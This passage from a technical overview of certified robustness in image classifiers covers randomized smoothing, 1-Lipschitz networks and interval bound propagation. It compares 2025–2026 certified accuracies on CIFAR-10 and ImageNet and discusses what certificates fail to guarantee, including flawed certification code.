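An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, which it reaches when all d values change by ε. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.58 becomes 0.58/√3072 ≈ 0.0105, or 2.7/255. On ImageNet it becomes 0.58/√150528 ≈ 0.0015, or 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this kind of conversion has nevertheless produced some of the best ℓ∞ guarantees.

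Certifying RobustBench's ℓ∞ budgets this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, a radius of 6.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1.6, or about 408 brightness levels on a 256-level scale.

Larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Shrinking a photograph from 224 to 56 pixels wide averages every 16 pixels into one and cuts the noise to a quarter. σ could therefore grow with the width of the image, which would make up for the division by √d, but the recent tests below use a σ of at most 1 on both datasets.

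### 1-Lipschitz networks

The 1-Lipschitz networks that Prach and Lampert trained need no noise and no votes. If the input moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the list of class scores also moves by at most r. In the worst case, the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2 · r. One pass through the network therefore gives a certified radius of

R = (z_y − max{zⱼ : j ≠ y}) / √2,

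where y here is the predicted class. A lead of 0.34, for example, certifies a radius of 0.24. Unlike smoothing, this guarantee involves no chance.

A large lead for the top-scoring class does not make a classifier robust if its scores can change quickly as the image changes. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which disappeared within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

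A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, so this value must not exceed 1. Orthogonal matrices are popular because they preserve length exactly, which keeps the signal from fading over many layers. A penalty during training keeps the weights only roughly orthogonal. Developers can enforce the limit exactly by using a formula to compute the weights from unrestricted parameters, or by having the optimiser move only among orthogonal matrices. Training must also reward a large lead, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

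These rules exclude the attention layers of standard transformers, which multiply parts of the input together, so their output can change arbitrarily fast. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced attention and convolution with an operation that shifts some of the channels by one position, so that neighbouring parts of the image mix. Shifting preserves length, and it takes so little computation that they could train networks with up to two billion parameters.

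### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works directly with ℓ∞ budgets. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for each input value x and computes a range for every value in each later layer. If the bottom of the correct class's score range is above the top of every other class's range, the image has a certificate.

The ranges are usually too wide because IBP ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two inputs a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a − b between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer adds these two results, IBP gives a range from 0.6 to 1.4, but the sum is 2a, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Complete verifiers avoid them by splitting the problem into many cases, but their running time can grow exponentially.

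Certified training tightens the ranges by minimising a loss computed from them. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Networks trained only on the upper bound lose a lot of clean accuracy, and adversarially trained ones are hard to certify, so the best current methods combine the two losses. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the IBP loss with a term that trains the network's outputs on attacked images to match an adversarially trained teacher's outputs on unaltered ones. Matching the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

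Progress in this area may be slower than it looks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automatic search to tune older and newer methods equally carefully, and found that many published settings were poorly tuned. With better settings, the advances of recent years were much smaller than reported, especially at larger budgets, and no method was best at every balance between clean and certified accuracy.

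### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent smoothing results use diffusion models or ideas from them. A diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy in one step before an ordinary classifier sees it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. DiffPure also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but it does not count votes or prove a radius. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the denoiser misjudges some of the noise and leaves images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that caused especially harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

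Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to represent noisy and less noisy versions of an image alike, so it needs no separate denoiser. Their smaller ImageNet model certified an image in 6 seconds using 10,000 noisy copies, while one earlier diffusion method took 52 minutes.

The table compares certified accuracies with the attack-tested accuracies given earlier for the same ℓ2 budgets. Hu and colleagues used slightly different budgets, shown in brackets.

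| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | Lei and colleagues, smoothing | Hu and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz | Attack-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | – | – | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 69.6% | 73.4% | 68.6% (0.28) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% | 61.4% | 55.8% (0.42) | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 39.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | – | – | 41.2% | – |
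| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | 64.0% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | 51.2% | 22.4% | – |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 40% | 32.6% | – | 70.4% |

Smoothing has improved a great deal since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. It is still far behind the attack-tested models. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5, the gap is about 24 points, but most of it exists before any attack. Hedayatnia and colleagues' model classifies 75.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the attack-tested model.

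The smoothing figures come from small samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so chance could easily shift their results by four or five points. The figures also depend on test conditions. An earlier method that uses a pretrained denoiser and classifier has a certified accuracy of 54% at a budget of 1.0 in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison, but 41.4% in Lei and colleagues'. Hedayatnia and colleagues' lead over Lei and colleagues may therefore be partly due to the choice of classifier and images. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues list SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, at 63.4%, slightly ahead of their own, while Lei and colleagues list it at 54.0%.

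Training with generated images greatly improved the accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, consistent with the dependence on data that Prach and Lampert measured. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. Adding the images raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at a budget of 0.14, from 58.8% to 68.0% at 0.28 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 0.42. Enlarging the network further without generated images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. A network twice as large, trained with generated images, reached the figures in the table.

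Certificates compare much less favourably under ℓ∞. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 3.0, their largest. By the conversion above, this radius covers an ℓ∞ budget of just under 2/255. A budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, but 10,000 copies with σ = 1 cannot certify a radius above 3.2, so their certified accuracy would be zero. Attack-tested models reach 71.0% at 4/255.

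### Outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only the chosen norm and radius. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by one level is a change nobody would notice, but its ℓ2 length is about 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.0 does not cover it.

The proof also shows only that the answer is stable. If a classifier confidently labels a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that every nearby image will also be labelled a cat. Certified accuracy excludes such errors, which can be identified because the test images have labels. Images in actual use have no labels, so a large radius is no evidence that the answer is correct.

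The software that computes a certificate can be wrong. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues audited GloRo, a method for training and certifying networks with a known Lipschitz bound, and found flaws in its code. These flaws allowed a model to receive certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples were common within that distance. The power method, a popular way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, is a more general source of error. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the network look smoother than it is and the certified radius too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this problem, but floating-point rounding can still invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.
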